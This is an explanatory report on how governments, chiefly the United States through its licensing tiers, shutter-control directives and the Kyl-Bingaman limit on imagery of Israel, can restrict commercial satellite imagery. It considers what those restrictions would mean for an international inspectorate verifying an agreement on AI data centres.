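# Government control over commercial satellite imagery and what it means for international inspectors

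## How commercial satellite imagery is sold and who can stop a sale

Commercial satellite imagery is images of the Earth that private satellite operators sell to armies, intelligence agencies, insurers, commodity traders, newspapers and researchers. Every operator works under the law of a country, called the licensing state, which can limit what the satellites photograph, how sharp the images are and who receives them.

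Those limits matter to international inspectorates, the bodies that check whether states keep an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already buys commercial imagery. No inspectorate for AI exists, but if states agreed to limit or declare their large AI data centres, an inspectorate for that agreement would probably want the same kind of imagery.

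An inspectorate could ask friendly governments for images from their spy satellites instead of buying commercial ones, but those governments would choose which pictures to hand over, and the other members would have little way to check them. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes an example from the 2026 Iran war. Iran released satellite images of damage to American bases. Washington Post reporters compared them with commercial images and pictures from a European public satellite, and concluded that they looked genuine. In older commercial images, the reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian pictures did not show. An inspectorate that buys its own images can choose the place and date, order a second picture from a competing company, and confront a state with the result without exposing anyone's secret satellite.

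### From order to delivery

A customer can search an operator's archive for an existing image or order a new one, which is called tasking. Planet, a San Francisco company with more than two hundred satellites, publishes its tasking procedure in unusual detail in *Tasking API*, its manual for customers who order through software.

To order a picture from Planet, the customer sends coordinates and a period of time. For a single point, Planet photographs a 5 by 5 km square around it. The customer can pick a time for the picture ("assured" tasking) or leave the timing to Planet within a window ("flexible" tasking). According to Planet's *Flexible Tasking*, 14 days is a common window. Planet checks whether the order is feasible and may reject it. After accepting an order, Planet waits for a satellite with spare capacity and a clear sky. Because capacity is limited, Planet prices some orders by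 adding up the cost of the other orders it had to cancel to make room.

Next, Planet sends the instruction to a satellite, which takes the picture and transmits it to a ground station (the downlink). The raw data then needs processing. For Pelican, Planet's newest high-resolution fleet, the satellite's own position readings place an image only to within 75 to 100 m of its true location, according to Planet's *Pelican Overview*. Software then matches the image against older reference pictures, which are accurate to about 5 m on reasonably flat ground, and corrects the distortion caused by hills and valleys. Large new construction can degrade the match because the reference pictures do not show it yet, so image locations may be less accurate at building sites that inspectors need to watch.

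Planet also checks the image's quality, and if the image doesn't meet the order's specifications, the company can try again until the order expires. According to *Tasking Tips*, a reseller's help page, a standard order allows up to 15% cloud cover from Vantor and Planet and 10% from Airbus. On a 25 km² image, 15% is nearly 4 km², so an order can count as filled even if cloud hides the building the customer wanted to see.

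Delivery can be quick. A first, roughly processed image from Planet's older SkySat satellites is typically ready two hours after capture, according to Planet's *SkySat*. Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, advertises downlinks as little as 15 minutes after collection. Customers can follow a site over months by placing a standing order, which at Planet can cover up to 365 images, at most one a day.

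The customer receives the image under a separate licence, a contract that sets which products the customer gets and how it may use them. These contracts can exclude a seller's best satellites. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a guide for researchers who use satellite images, notes that as of 2026 one US government licence for commercial imagery does not include WorldView Legion, Vantor's newest satellites.

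An order can also become visible to others. Planet gives the trimmed image only to the organisation that ordered it, but the full scene can go into the archive, where other customers can buy it. The ordering organisation can delay this for up to 30 days from capture. After that, an inspected state with an archive subscription could find a recent image of its own facility and guess that someone had ordered it.

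Some customers operate part of the system themselves. L3Harris' *WorldView Legion* (2025), a data sheet for the satellites, describes "direct access", in which a customer sends orders from its own site and receives the images there, using its own encryption keys. The customer gets images sooner, but the seller's licence still covers the equipment that receives them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the American rulebook for these companies, the licensed system includes every component that receives or preprocesses the data, whoever owns it.

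### Sharpness, return visits and radar

Sellers describe sharpness by ground sample distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. A smaller figure means a sharper image. At 3 m, a car 4.5 m long fills one or two pixels and appears as a speck, if at all. At 30 cm, the same car is 15 pixels long, and the image has a hundred times as many pixels for the same area.

Advertised resolution depends on the viewing angle and on processing. The Polar Geospatial Center gives 34 cm for WorldView Legion when the satellite looks straight down, and the figure grows as the satellite looks sideways. Planet produces its 50 cm SkySat images by combining several exposures into a finer one. The American rules apply the term "resolution" to "unenhanced" data, meaning the instrument's output before anyone derives something further from it.

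Most commercial imaging satellites are optical. They record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear view. Planet's small Dove satellites, for instance, work only where the sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon. Synthetic aperture radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A radar image shows how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, and takes more training to read than a photograph.

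The figures in the table come from the companies themselves. Those for Vantor and SkySat are from the pages already mentioned, and those for the Doves are from Planet. The figures for the sharpest satellites of the European group Airbus are from its *Pléiades Neo*. Those for the Finnish radar company ICEYE are from its product page, *Gen4*, and from slides that Tolpekin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented for the company in June.

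| Operator and fleet | Type | Sharpest image | Visits to one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor, 10 satellites | optical | 30 cm | up to 15 a day |
| Airbus, Pléiades Neo, 2 satellites | optical | 30 cm | at least 2 a day |
| Planet, SkySat, 15 satellites | optical | 50 cm | up to 10 a day |
| Planet, Doves | optical | 3 m | about 1 a day |
| ICEYE, radar fleet | radar | 16 cm (newest generation) | 5 to 10 a day |

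These are best cases, and the sources do not always agree. One Airbus page lists two visits a day, while a second lists one. ICEYE's product page gives a return time of under 15 minutes "with constellation", which would mean about a hundred visits a day, while the slides give 5 to 10. The slides seem the safer guide to what a customer gets now. They also give 25 cm as the finest resolution and 72 as the number of satellites launched, while the European Space Agency's *About ICEYE* page gives 82 for 2026. Both numbers count launches, so they may include satellites that no longer work.

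An optical satellite passing over a site may not get a usable picture, because of cloud, darkness or another customer's order. Planet's Doves avoid the last problem because they photograph nearly all land every day, whether or not anyone has asked. This makes Planet's archive particularly useful to inspectors, since it can hold images of a site from before anyone suspected it.

Sellers expect to offer sharper images, taken more often. In April, Vantor (2026) announced a fleet of satellites with 40 cm resolution from 2027 and a pair with 20 cm resolution from 2029. Together with its existing satellites, these should photograph some places every 15 minutes. Airbus (2026) plans to launch its first satellite with 20 cm resolution in early 2028.

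China has commercial suppliers too. One of them, MizarVision, published images of American military activity during the 2026 war. In May the United States sanctioned it and two other Chinese firms for providing imagery to Iran.

### Why a state controls a private satellite

A company that photographs the Earth from orbit needs its own government's consent, but not the consent of the countries it photographs. This requirement comes from the United Nations' 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for everything their nationals, including private companies, do in space, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activity. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it.

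So a state that let a company fly satellites without a licence would breach the treaty. But Article VI does not oblige a state to black out areas or blur images. Governments chose to add the power to do so to licences that the treaty already required. The treaty also does not specify which state is the "appropriate" one. The American rules cover any system operated from within the United States and any system that an American person or company operates anywhere, so a company with ties to two countries may well answer to both governments.

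The international text that deals directly with satellite images is weaker. The UN General Assembly adopted the *Principles relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space* without a vote on 3 December 1986. They were a Cold War compromise. According to a paper for the UN's space office, UNOOSA (2005), socialist states and many developing countries feared unlimited observation of their territory and wanted restrictive rules based on sovereignty. Other states wanted open observation, with access to the data for all on equal terms. The negotiators dropped the proposed requirement that a state consent before others observe it, and the Principles do not bind states as a treaty would.

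In exchange, the observed state got Principle XII. The full text, in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on the reports of the Special Political Committee*, gives the "sensed State" access to the raw and processed data about its own territory as soon as they are produced, "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms". It also gives access, on the same terms, to available analysis held by other states that take part in remote sensing. Principle XIV makes states responsible for private operators, in line with Article VI of the treaty.

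This right of access does not help an inspectorate, because Principle XII grants it only to the state in the picture, and an inspectorate has no territory. Principle VIII calls on the United Nations and its agencies to promote cooperation in remote sensing but does not entitle them to data. Principle I also defines remote sensing as observation for managing natural resources, land use and the environment, so checking an arms or AI agreement arguably falls outside the Principles.

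The American rules turn part of Principle XII into a binding duty. If a government requests unenhanced data about its own territory, a licensed company must offer it promptly and on reasonable terms, unless a law or a licence condition forbids it. The inspected state therefore has a better claim to images of its own facilities than the inspectorate does. It could request the images and pass them to the inspectors, but they would then again depend on what a government chose to give them.

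### Four ways to keep an image from a customer

Since an inspectorate has no right to buy, it can buy only as long as the seller is free and willing to sell. A government can interfere with that in four ways:

- It can use the licence, either by writing a restriction into it or by ordering the company to stop collecting or distributing images of an area for a time, a power known as shutter control (the American form of the order is the limited-operations directive).
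- It can set a resolution limit, so that the company may sell images of a place only if they are no sharper than a fixed ground sample distance, as American licences do for Israel.
- It can use its power as a buyer, by purchasing all the imagery of an area so that nobody else can have it, as the Pentagon did over Afghanistan in October 2001, or by cutting off a partner from images it has paid for, as the United States did to Ukraine in 2025.
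- It can simply ask, and the company may then delay or refuse images without any legal order, as Planet did over the Middle East in 2026 after what it described as a request from the US government.

A company may also withhold images voluntarily, either on its own judgement or because a government asked it to, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which. Planet told CJR that its decision to restrict access in April 2026 followed an American request to all imagery providers, while Vantor, which also restricted access, said it had received no explicit request. How voluntary such a decision is depends on the company's other customers. Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, which gives it reasons to agree to a government request beyond the terms of its licence.

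All four methods work best against a customer with a single supplier. A licence binds only companies under the issuing state's law, and a purchase covers only the satellites whose time the government buys. When Planet stopped supplying pictures of the Gulf in 2026, some journalists bought high-resolution images from Airbus, at prices in the low hundreds of dollars each. Others used free but much coarser pictures from Europe's public Copernicus satellites.

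## US licensing rules and the power to order imaging stopped

Vantor and Planet, which sell much of the sharpest optical imagery, work under American licences. The US government can order licensed satellites to stop imaging, but since 2020 that power has covered only some of them, and there is no public record of the government ever using it.

### From the 1992 Act to the 2020 rule

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 allows the Secretary of Commerce to license private imaging satellites, none of which existed when Congress passed it. The secretary delegated this job to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather and ocean agency inside the Commerce Department. In 1994 President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 23 let companies get licences for satellites sharp enough to be of military interest. In exchange, the government kept the right to interrupt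 their imaging in a crisis, the origin of shutter control.

Under a rule that NOAA adopted in 2006, government departments negotiated the conditions of each licence in private. A company could wait 120 days or more and then find unexpected restrictions in its licence. The Commerce Department dropped this process when it issued the current regulations, citing the industry's growth in the United States and abroad. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and the department estimated that foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 systems since 2006. American licences stopped radar companies from taking images finer than 0.5 m, while some foreign companies sold radar images at 0.24 m. The restriction lost American companies customers and did little to keep detailed images from anyone willing to buy abroad.

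President Trump ordered a review of the licensing rules in 2018. The first draft of a new rule, published in 2019, sorted satellites by the risk they posed to national security, and companies complained that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. The final rule, in force since 20 July 2020, is based instead on whether customers can already buy comparable images elsewhere. An American restriction achieves little if a foreign company sells them. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, told Breaking Defense (2020) that much of the burden had shifted from the companies to the national security community. Armies can now rely less on licence restrictions to keep things hidden from satellites, so they have to cover or move them more often.

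### Who counts as the operator

Whoever operates the satellite's instrument must hold a licence, and the Code of Federal Regulations defines operating as having the final say over what the instrument collects. A firm that only relays commands through its ground station does not need a licence. Under this definition, a customer who places an ordinary tasking order does not need one either, since the seller can still refuse the order.

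An inspectorate that wanted more control could pay to put its own camera on an American company's satellite and choose the camera's targets. The inspectorate, rather than the satellite's owner, would then be the operator. It would need an American licence to run the camera from inside the United States, because the rule applies to every entity except the US government. Whether it would need one to run the camera from abroad is less clear. The *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024), a set of slides from the Office of Space Commerce, which now issues the licences, lists instruments carried on other companies' satellites among the continuing challenges for the rule.

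### The three tiers

The Commerce Department places a proposed satellite system in one of three tiers within seven days of telling the company that its application is complete. The tier determines the licence's conditions.

| Tier | Who already sells comparable images | Must obey limited-operations directives | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one seller without an American licence | No | Nine standard conditions |
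| 2 | Only American licensees | Yes | The standard conditions, plus a consent rule for detailed pictures of other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | The same as Tier 2, plus temporary conditions if Defense or State asks for them |

The nine standard conditions are mostly administrative. For instance, the company must certify once a year that the facts in its licence are still correct, and must admit government inspectors at 48 hours' notice. The conditions also include the resolution limit for Israel and the duty to offer governments images of their own territory.

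The comparison depends mainly on two definitions. Images are "substantially the same" if a customer could use one as a market substitute for the other. The department considers sharpness, how often and at what time of day the satellites pass, which parts of the spectrum they record, and what restrictions foreign governments impose. Images are "available" if someone other than a government can readily and consistently get them. This includes free images from Europe's Copernicus satellites but not pictures from another country's spy satellites.

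Suppose a company in Colorado plans a fleet that will take 20 cm optical images of any site every half hour, starting in 2027, and promises to sell ordinary customers nothing sharper than 50 cm. The department would still put the fleet in Tier 3, because it judges what the satellites can do, and no company, American or foreign, sells 20 cm images at that rate.

The Secretaries of Defense and State now have 21 days to propose temporary conditions. The Secretary of Defense might, for example, propose that a company sell no more than two images a day of certain bases. The Secretary of Commerce must then consider six things, including whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would be effective against it, and whether something less restrictive would do. On all six, however, Commerce must accept the proposing secretary's findings as final. Commerce's remaining job is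 to make the condition as narrow as it can and check that it is lawful.

The license condition can last for one year from when the government first gets usable images from the fleet. The Commerce Department can extend it twice, by a year each time. After three years, it can continue only if the Secretary of Defense or Secretary of State personally requests it.

If the condition expires and the company starts to sell half-hourly images of everything, those images are available from an American seller, so the fleet moves to Tier 2. It then has no temporary conditions but must still obey directives. If a European company later begins to sell 20 cm images but its satellites pass only twice a day, the department could still find that customers have no substitute for half-hourly images. Once a foreign seller matches the fleet on both resolution and frequency, the fleet moves to Tier 1 and no longer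 has to obey directives. If that seller then goes bankrupt, the fleet stays in Tier 1, because a system moves to a higher-numbered tier only if the company asks for a licence change that would put it there.

Frequent revisits have been one of the main reasons for temporary conditions. According to Breaking Defense, NOAA created a category called Rapid Revisit Imaging Systems for companies that photograph the same place more often than their foreign competitors can. It treated these systems as Tier 3. The worry was that a rapid series of pictures would reveal changes in activity at secret American facilities, or troop movements in a war. The restrictions applied to places on a "Persistent Imaging Location List", according to ExecutiveGov.

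This makes a company's tier hard to guess from the advertised sharpness of its images. Vantor and Airbus both sell 30 cm images, which points to Tier 1 for Vantor. But Vantor advertises far more visits a day than Airbus does, and the department could decide that a customer who needs the extra visits can't get them elsewhere. American radar companies probably have a better claim to Tier 1, as long as the Finnish company ICEYE matches the sharpness and frequency of their images.

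### Which companies must obey a directive

Secondary accounts disagree about which companies are subject to shutter control. The website Viventine describes it as a power over Tier 3 companies only, and one that ends when their temporary conditions expire. Defense One (2023) describes it as a general feature of American imaging licences.

Both are wrong about the present rule. The duty to obey limited-operations directives appears in sections 960.9 and 960.10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which cover Tier 2 and Tier 3 respectively, but not in section 960.8, which lists the conditions for all licensees. In Tier 3, the duty is separate from the temporary conditions and does not expire with them. The regulator's 2024 slides also list a "shutter control condition" for Tiers 2 and 3 and none for Tier 1.

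A standard condition in every licence requires the company to operate its system so as to preserve national security, but only in the ways the licence's other conditions specify. Under section 960.11, the government cannot add conditions to a licence later. To stop a Tier 1 company, it would therefore have to use another law, buy the images or ask the company to stop.

### How the government issues a directive

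The procedure comes from a memorandum that the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and the Interior and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded in April 2017. The 2020 rule includes it as an appendix. It works as follows:

1. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State finds a reason to interrupt normal business. Defense acts on national security grounds, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the country's top military officer. State acts on grounds of international obligations or foreign policy.
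2. The departments try to agree on terms, first among their staff. If that fails, the Secretary of Commerce takes it up personally with the other secretary. Defense or State can skip this step by determining that the matter is too urgent.
3. The Secretary of Defense or State decides on the restrictions and describes the interest at risk. Nobody below the rank of secretary or acting secretary can make this decision.
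4. Commerce immediately notifies the companies. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Compliance and Monitoring*, a web page for licensees, its staff send the directive by phone or email. The company must acknowledge it at once, and must report any failure to comply as soon as possible.
5. If the Secretary of Commerce thinks the restrictions are inappropriate, he or she imposes them anyway and objects at the same time. The president's national security adviser can then bring the cabinet members together or refer the dispute to the president. They have a target of seven working days.
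6. The order ends when the compliance staff, on instructions from the appropriate authority, tell the company that it no longer applies.

The department that issues the licence cannot block an order to stop imaging, and the company must comply while the secretaries are still disputing it. This process is much faster than the one for disputes over licence conditions, which can go through three committees, with five working days to object at each level, before reaching the cabinet.

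The grounds are broad, since "foreign policy" could cover an ally's request that its facilities not be photographed. The memorandum allows a directive for national security *or* for foreign policy, while the rule joins the two with "and", and the rule prevails where they conflict. A company could therefore argue that the government has to show both. But it is more likely that either is enough, because a different secretary is responsible for each.

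Under the memorandum, an order should cover the smallest area and the shortest period necessary. There is no maximum in square kilometres or days, so an order could in principle last as long as a war. The departments should also consider milder measures than a full stop, such as delaying the images, lowering their quality, obscuring part of them or narrowing what the satellite can photograph. An inspectorate following the construction of a large building over months would lose little from a two-week delay, but blurred images might hide what it was looking for.

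The memorandum contains no exception for international bodies. Defense or State could write one into a particular directive, since a directive can restrict distribution without stopping collection, but neither has to. The memorandum also states that it creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not use it to sue over an order that covered too large an area. The rule lets companies file administrative appeals against some decisions, including their tier and the conditions in their licence, but not against directives. It also excludes appeals to the extent that they involve military or foreign affairs.

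A company in Tier 2 or 3 must be ready to comply at any time. It has to name a contact person and be able to encrypt its commands and images on demand. During a directive, it must give officials immediate access to any part of its system. That includes customers' receiving stations, so American officials might ask to see an inspectorate's own direct-access station. If a company breaks the rules, the government can fine it or ask a court to suspend or end its licence.

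### Conditions removed in 2023 and changes since

The first set of temporary conditions reached its three-year limit on 19 July 2023. NOAA then removed 39 temporary conditions from Tier 3 licences, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). It dropped all current conditions on X-band radar, a common type of imaging radar, and some of those on rapid revisits. Companies could now take and sell images of all but "less than 1%" of the Earth's surface using certain imaging modes that had been restricted worldwide.

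One per cent of the Earth's surface is about 5 million km², which is larger than India, so "less than 1%" could cover a great many military bases and other sensitive sites. A buyer cannot check whether a particular place is among them, because NOAA did not publish a detailed list of the restrictions it had removed (Breaking Defense, 2023). The conditions also differ from company to company. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense that the outcome showed "a healthy process", since the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping the restrictions.

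NOAA kept only a small number of the temporary license conditions, at the request of the Secretary of Defense. The secretary must confirm them again every year, so a temporary condition can become more or less permanent if successive secretaries keep renewing it.

The Code of Federal Regulations as of August 2026 still contains the 2020 text of the rule. In February 2025, mass firings at NOAA left the licensing unit, which applies the rule, without senior staff, and it told companies to write to NOAA's lawyers instead, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The decision to issue a directive does not depend on this unit, but the unit is supposed to send the order out and check that companies follow it. It also decides when foreign competition has become good enough to free an American company from Tier 2, so a shortage of staff could leave companies under shutter control for longer than intended.

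The one reform under discussion would leave most of this unchanged. The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification OSC Proposal March 2026* (2026) would create a certificate for new activities such as manufacturing in orbit and keep imaging satellites under their existing licences. One possible exception, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), is that the licensing office could accept the new certificate in place of its separate review by several departments for temporary conditions. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, reads the proposal the same way and adds that nobody yet knows what requirements an operator would have to meet for the certificate.

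### Sales to foreign customers

An American company does not need government approval under this rule to sell images to an international body. The 1992 Act does require companies to notify the government of any "significant or substantial foreign agreement", which could be read to cover a large contract with an inspectorate. When the Commerce Department proposed its new rule in 2019, some companies feared that even a small sale abroad would require a change to their licence.

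The final rule narrowed the term, so a foreign agreement now counts as significant only if carrying it out would change a fact written in the licence. The explanation published with the Code of Federal Regulations text gives two examples. A company that sells images to a foreign government or firm and delivers them through a cloud service can sign without asking or telling the department, because the licence does not list who receives images. If the company instead sends the images straight from the satellite to a new ground station at the customer's site, it needs approval, because the licence lists ground stations. The department consults Defense and State as appropriate and must answer within 60 days, unless it and the company agree to take longer.

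An inspectorate that downloads finished images would not have to deal with the licensing office. If it wanted its own direct-access station, the US government could refuse before the first image arrived. An agreement giving the inspectorate control over an instrument would probably need approval too, because the licence names whoever owns, controls or manages the instrument if that is not the company itself.

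Companies selling under this rule must still obey other American laws, such as sanctions. A directive can also restrict what a company distributes regardless of the contracts it has signed, so a sale does not protect the customer from later restrictions. Since the rule allows limits on distribution as well as collection, a directive could probably cover images already in the company's archive, including ones the customer has ordered but not yet received.

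### Has the government ever used a directive?

As far as the public record shows, the US government has never used shutter control, its power to order commercial satellite imaging stopped. The earliest evidence comes from Mark Brender of Space Imaging, which sold the first sharp commercial satellite images. He told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the government had never applied the shutter-control clause in the company's licence during its three and a half years of operation. That period included the start of the war in Afghanistan, when the government instead limited access to images through an exclusive contract. In November 2023, Defense One reported that shutter control had still never been used.

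The 2026 Iran war would have been an obvious occasion for such an order, and both of the large American sellers, Planet and Vantor, restricted their images. In March, however, both companies told reporters that no government had ordered them to, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. When Planet tightened its restrictions in April, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the company was complying with a request from the US government, while TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* quoted Planet's statement that it would "voluntarily withhold" the images. Planet's wording suggests that it had not received an order, since it would have had to obey one.

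In November, Abdel-Ghani (2026) summarised a New York Times report that the Trump administration was putting new pressure on companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones. The summary describes pressure and does not mention a formal order, although its headline is *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*.

The government may still have issued a directive without the public knowing. The memorandum requires Commerce to notify the companies and the White House, but not the public, and it restricts the release of classified or otherwise protected information. An order covering one site for a few days could have gone unnoticed, but one covering a whole region would be much harder to keep quiet because many customers would lose access on the same day and ask why.

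The government may have done without directives because it had easier options. A directive requires a cabinet member's personal decision and applies only to Tiers 2 and 3, whereas officials can phone an operator in any tier without that decision. The regulator's 2024 slides describe the aim of the 2020 reform as "hyper-tailored shutter control for emergencies", so officials seem to have expected to use shutter control rarely.

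### The free-speech objection

A government order that keeps a satellite image from news organisations prevents them from publishing it. American constitutional law calls this a prior restraint and restricts it more tightly than punishment after publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close scandalous newspapers, and held that prior restraint was permissible only in "exceptional cases". Justia's legal commentary *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* notes that later cases did little to clarify the doctrine.

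When NOAA issued an earlier version of its rules in 2000, imaging companies complained mainly that the rules set no standard by which political appointees would decide that a threat to national security or foreign policy existed (Via Satellite, 2000). They also worried about investors, who dislike businesses that officials can close for unpredictable reasons. The present rule only partly answers the main complaint, because it requires officials to name the interest at risk but still accepts a standard as vague as "increased concerns for national security".

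The government can reply that *Near* included publishing the location of troops and the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime among its examples of exceptional cases. A picture of an air base during a war comes close to that. The government can also argue that a directive regulates the operation of a satellite, which requires a licence, and that newspapers remain free to print any image they get from elsewhere. Finally, it can cite the memorandum's call for the smallest area and the shortest period as evidence that the government restricts no more than it must.

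These arguments are much stronger for some directives than for others. An order to delay pictures of an air base for two weeks in wartime would have a good chance in court. An order to spare an ally embarrassment would have a much worse chance because the troop-movement examples don't cover it, though the rule also allows directives on foreign-policy grounds. Officials also face a stricter test for minor restrictions than for major ones. Before imposing a temporary condition on a Tier 3 licence, they must consider whether the risk is compelling and whether a milder measure would work, which is close to the test a court would apply. For a directive, which can stop imaging altogether, they are asked only to consider alternatives and keep the order small under the memorandum.

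No court has ruled on the government's power to order imaging stopped, since there has been no known directive to challenge. The substitutes for a directive are harder to challenge in court. Press lawyers called the 2001 purchase "checkbook shutter control", but the satellite-tracking company KeepTrack argues that such a deal creates no legal injury to sue over. A request that the company is free to refuse is hard to challenge for a similar reason.

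An inspectorate could not expect much help from the First Amendment, because the strongest claims belong to those who want to publish the images, and an inspectorate would want them to check on a state, perhaps in confidence. It would probably have to wait for a newspaper or the imaging company to sue, and a company that depends on Pentagon contracts has good reason not to sue.

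## The Kyl-Bingaman limit on imagery of Israel

American companies may not sell satellite images of Israel with a ground sample distance finer than 0.4 m. The limit has no end date and applies to every American licensee, including the Tier 1 companies that are exempt from shutter control. How strict it is depends on what foreign companies sell. Israel is the only country with such a limit. It "doesn't even apply to the U.S.", as Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* (2023).

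### The law and its origins

The limit comes from section 1064 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1997. The section is usually called the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, after two of its sponsors, Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman. It allows an American agency to license a company to collect or distribute satellite images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than images of Israel "available from commercial sources". The government may declassify its own spy satellite images of Israel only if they meet the same test.

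The Commerce Department sets the resolution limit in metres by checking what foreign companies sell, because the law does not specify a figure. A standard condition in every licence applies the limit. The department can therefore change the figure with a notice, but only Congress can abolish the limit.

*Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (Zerbini and Fradley, 2018) traces the law to four years of friction between Israel and the Clinton administration. In 1992 the United Arab Emirates tried to buy an imaging satellite from an American firm, and the State Department refused, reportedly in part because of Israeli pressure. In 1994 the American company Eyeglass announced a ground station in Riyadh that would have given Saudi Arabia sharp images of the whole region. After months of Israeli lobbying, Eyeglass promised that its satellites would not cover Israel. Meanwhile,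 Clinton declassified more than 860,000 old spy-satellite photographs. On 25 June 1996, Israel's most-read newspaper printed one of them, a 1971 picture of the nuclear reactor at Dimona, on its front page. Kyl introduced the amendment the next day.

### How the limit stayed at 2 metres

In November 1996, NOAA said that American companies could sell images of Israel with a resolution of 1 m. Russia was already selling photographs on film at 2 m, which American officials considered as good as digital images at 1 m. In July 1998, the State and Commerce Departments reversed this decision. They found that 1 m images were not "readily and reliably available" from foreign sellers and barred American companies from selling images sharper than 2 m.

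The companies complied by making their images coarser before selling them. Zerbini and Fradley compare how Google Earth showed two ancient sites 35 km apart. Tell Hesban in Jordan appeared in full detail, while Jericho in the West Bank appeared at a resolution of about 2 m, although the American satellite had probably photographed it at 0.5 m.

In 2006 NOAA promised to review the foreign supply of imagery at least once a year and publish the results. Zerbini and Fradley found only a brief mention of one review, in 2007, which left the limit unchanged.

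By then foreign competition was coming. Airbus launched its two Pléiades satellites in December 2011 and December 2012. They record images at 0.7 m, which software resamples to 0.5 m, and by the time of the 2018 study they had covered all of Israel and the Palestinian territories. South Korea's Kompsat-3A, launched in 2015, records at 0.55 m, and its images are sold at 0.4 m. At the time of the study, its archive covered only 6% of Israel and 16% of the Palestinian territories. Spanish and Anglo-Chinese operators also sold images of the area at 0.8 m or better.

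Zerbini and Fradley, both archaeologists, tried to buy some of these images from American retailers in 2017. The first retailer refused, then agreed after further checks. The second refused to sell Pléiades images sharper than 2 m but offered even sharper Kompsat-3A images of the same area. Neither retailer had a legal reason to refuse, because American resellers don't need an imaging licence and so aren't bound by the limit. Brothers later confirmed this on behalf of the regulator in *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (2020). The retailers had apparently treated an American rule about American satellites as a ban on all sharp images of Israel.

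### How the regulator tested foreign supply

NOAA, the regulator, was already conducting its own review when the study came out. In October 2018, its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) kept the limit at 2 m. NOAA acknowledged that foreign companies were taking sharper images but said that very few of them were for sale. It added that customers had to apply for these images and that the terms of sale often stopped them from passing the images on. Such terms are a weak reason for keeping the limit, since American companies also sell images under contracts that restrict their use.

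NOAA did not publish its method. According to EAMENA's *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza*, a later account from the Oxford project where Fradley worked, NOAA staff had anonymously approached retailers in the United States. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, a commentary from a Palestinian policy network, also describes attempted purchases and calls the logic circular. If these accounts are right, NOAA's evidence that sharp images were unavailable came from retailers who wrongly believed they couldn't sell them.

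The second review, in 2020, was more thorough. Brothers reported that 12 companies in 8 foreign countries operated optical satellites sharper than 2 m and had images for sale. The regulator contacted 16 operators and resellers. Five said they sold such images of Israel, seven said they did not, and four gave no clear answer. The regulator obtained 12 sample images and had the sharpness of each measured twice. The measurements differed from the advertised figures by less than 10 cm, and the sharpest sample measured 0.4 m. The sellers provided the samples for free, the regulator's director told a meeting that SpaceNews covered.

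In July 2020, the Commerce Department changed the resolution limit from 2 m to 0.4 m (Federal Register, 2020). It had found a few foreign sources that offered, or would soon offer, images sharper than 0.4 m, but did not consider those images readily available.

The regulator attributed the change since 2018 to a more global market, where resellers had made foreign images easier to get. EAMENA disputes this because the Pléiades satellites had been working since the early 2010s and Kompsat-3A since 2015. Resellers may well have become more helpful, but Fradley and Zerbini had bought Pléiades images from American resellers before the first review ended. According to Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, they gathered their evidence in two weeks, while the first official review took more than a year and reached the wrong answer.

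### The limit as it stands in 2026

The law is still in force, and the limit still appears to be 0.4 m. The Office of Space Commerce's list of its legal powers, *CRSRA Authorities*, included the restriction in January 2026, and the licence condition was still in the federal rulebook in August. The department promised to announce any new limit in the Federal Register, and there is no sign of a notice after July 2020.

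The limit covers radar as well as optical images. Brothers called it "instrument agnostic", although all 12 of her samples were optical. This makes it particularly strict for American radar companies. One of them, Umbra, was already producing 16 cm images in 2023, according to *US SAR Companies Get Significant Boost as NOAA Restrictions Expire* (Bamford, 2023). Coarsening a 16 cm image to 40 cm removes 84% of its pixels. The Finnish company ICEYE, which advertises the same resolution, isn't bound by the limit. If it readily sells such images of Israel, American radar companies have a good argument for a limit below 40 cm.

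The territory covered by the limit is less clear. The law mentions only Israel, so on a literal reading a company could sell sharper images of Gaza than of Tel Aviv. The 2020 notice does not define Israel's boundaries for this purpose. In practice, companies have also applied the limit to the West Bank, Gaza and the Golan Heights. Zerbini and Fradley attribute this to the United States not having recognised a Palestinian state.

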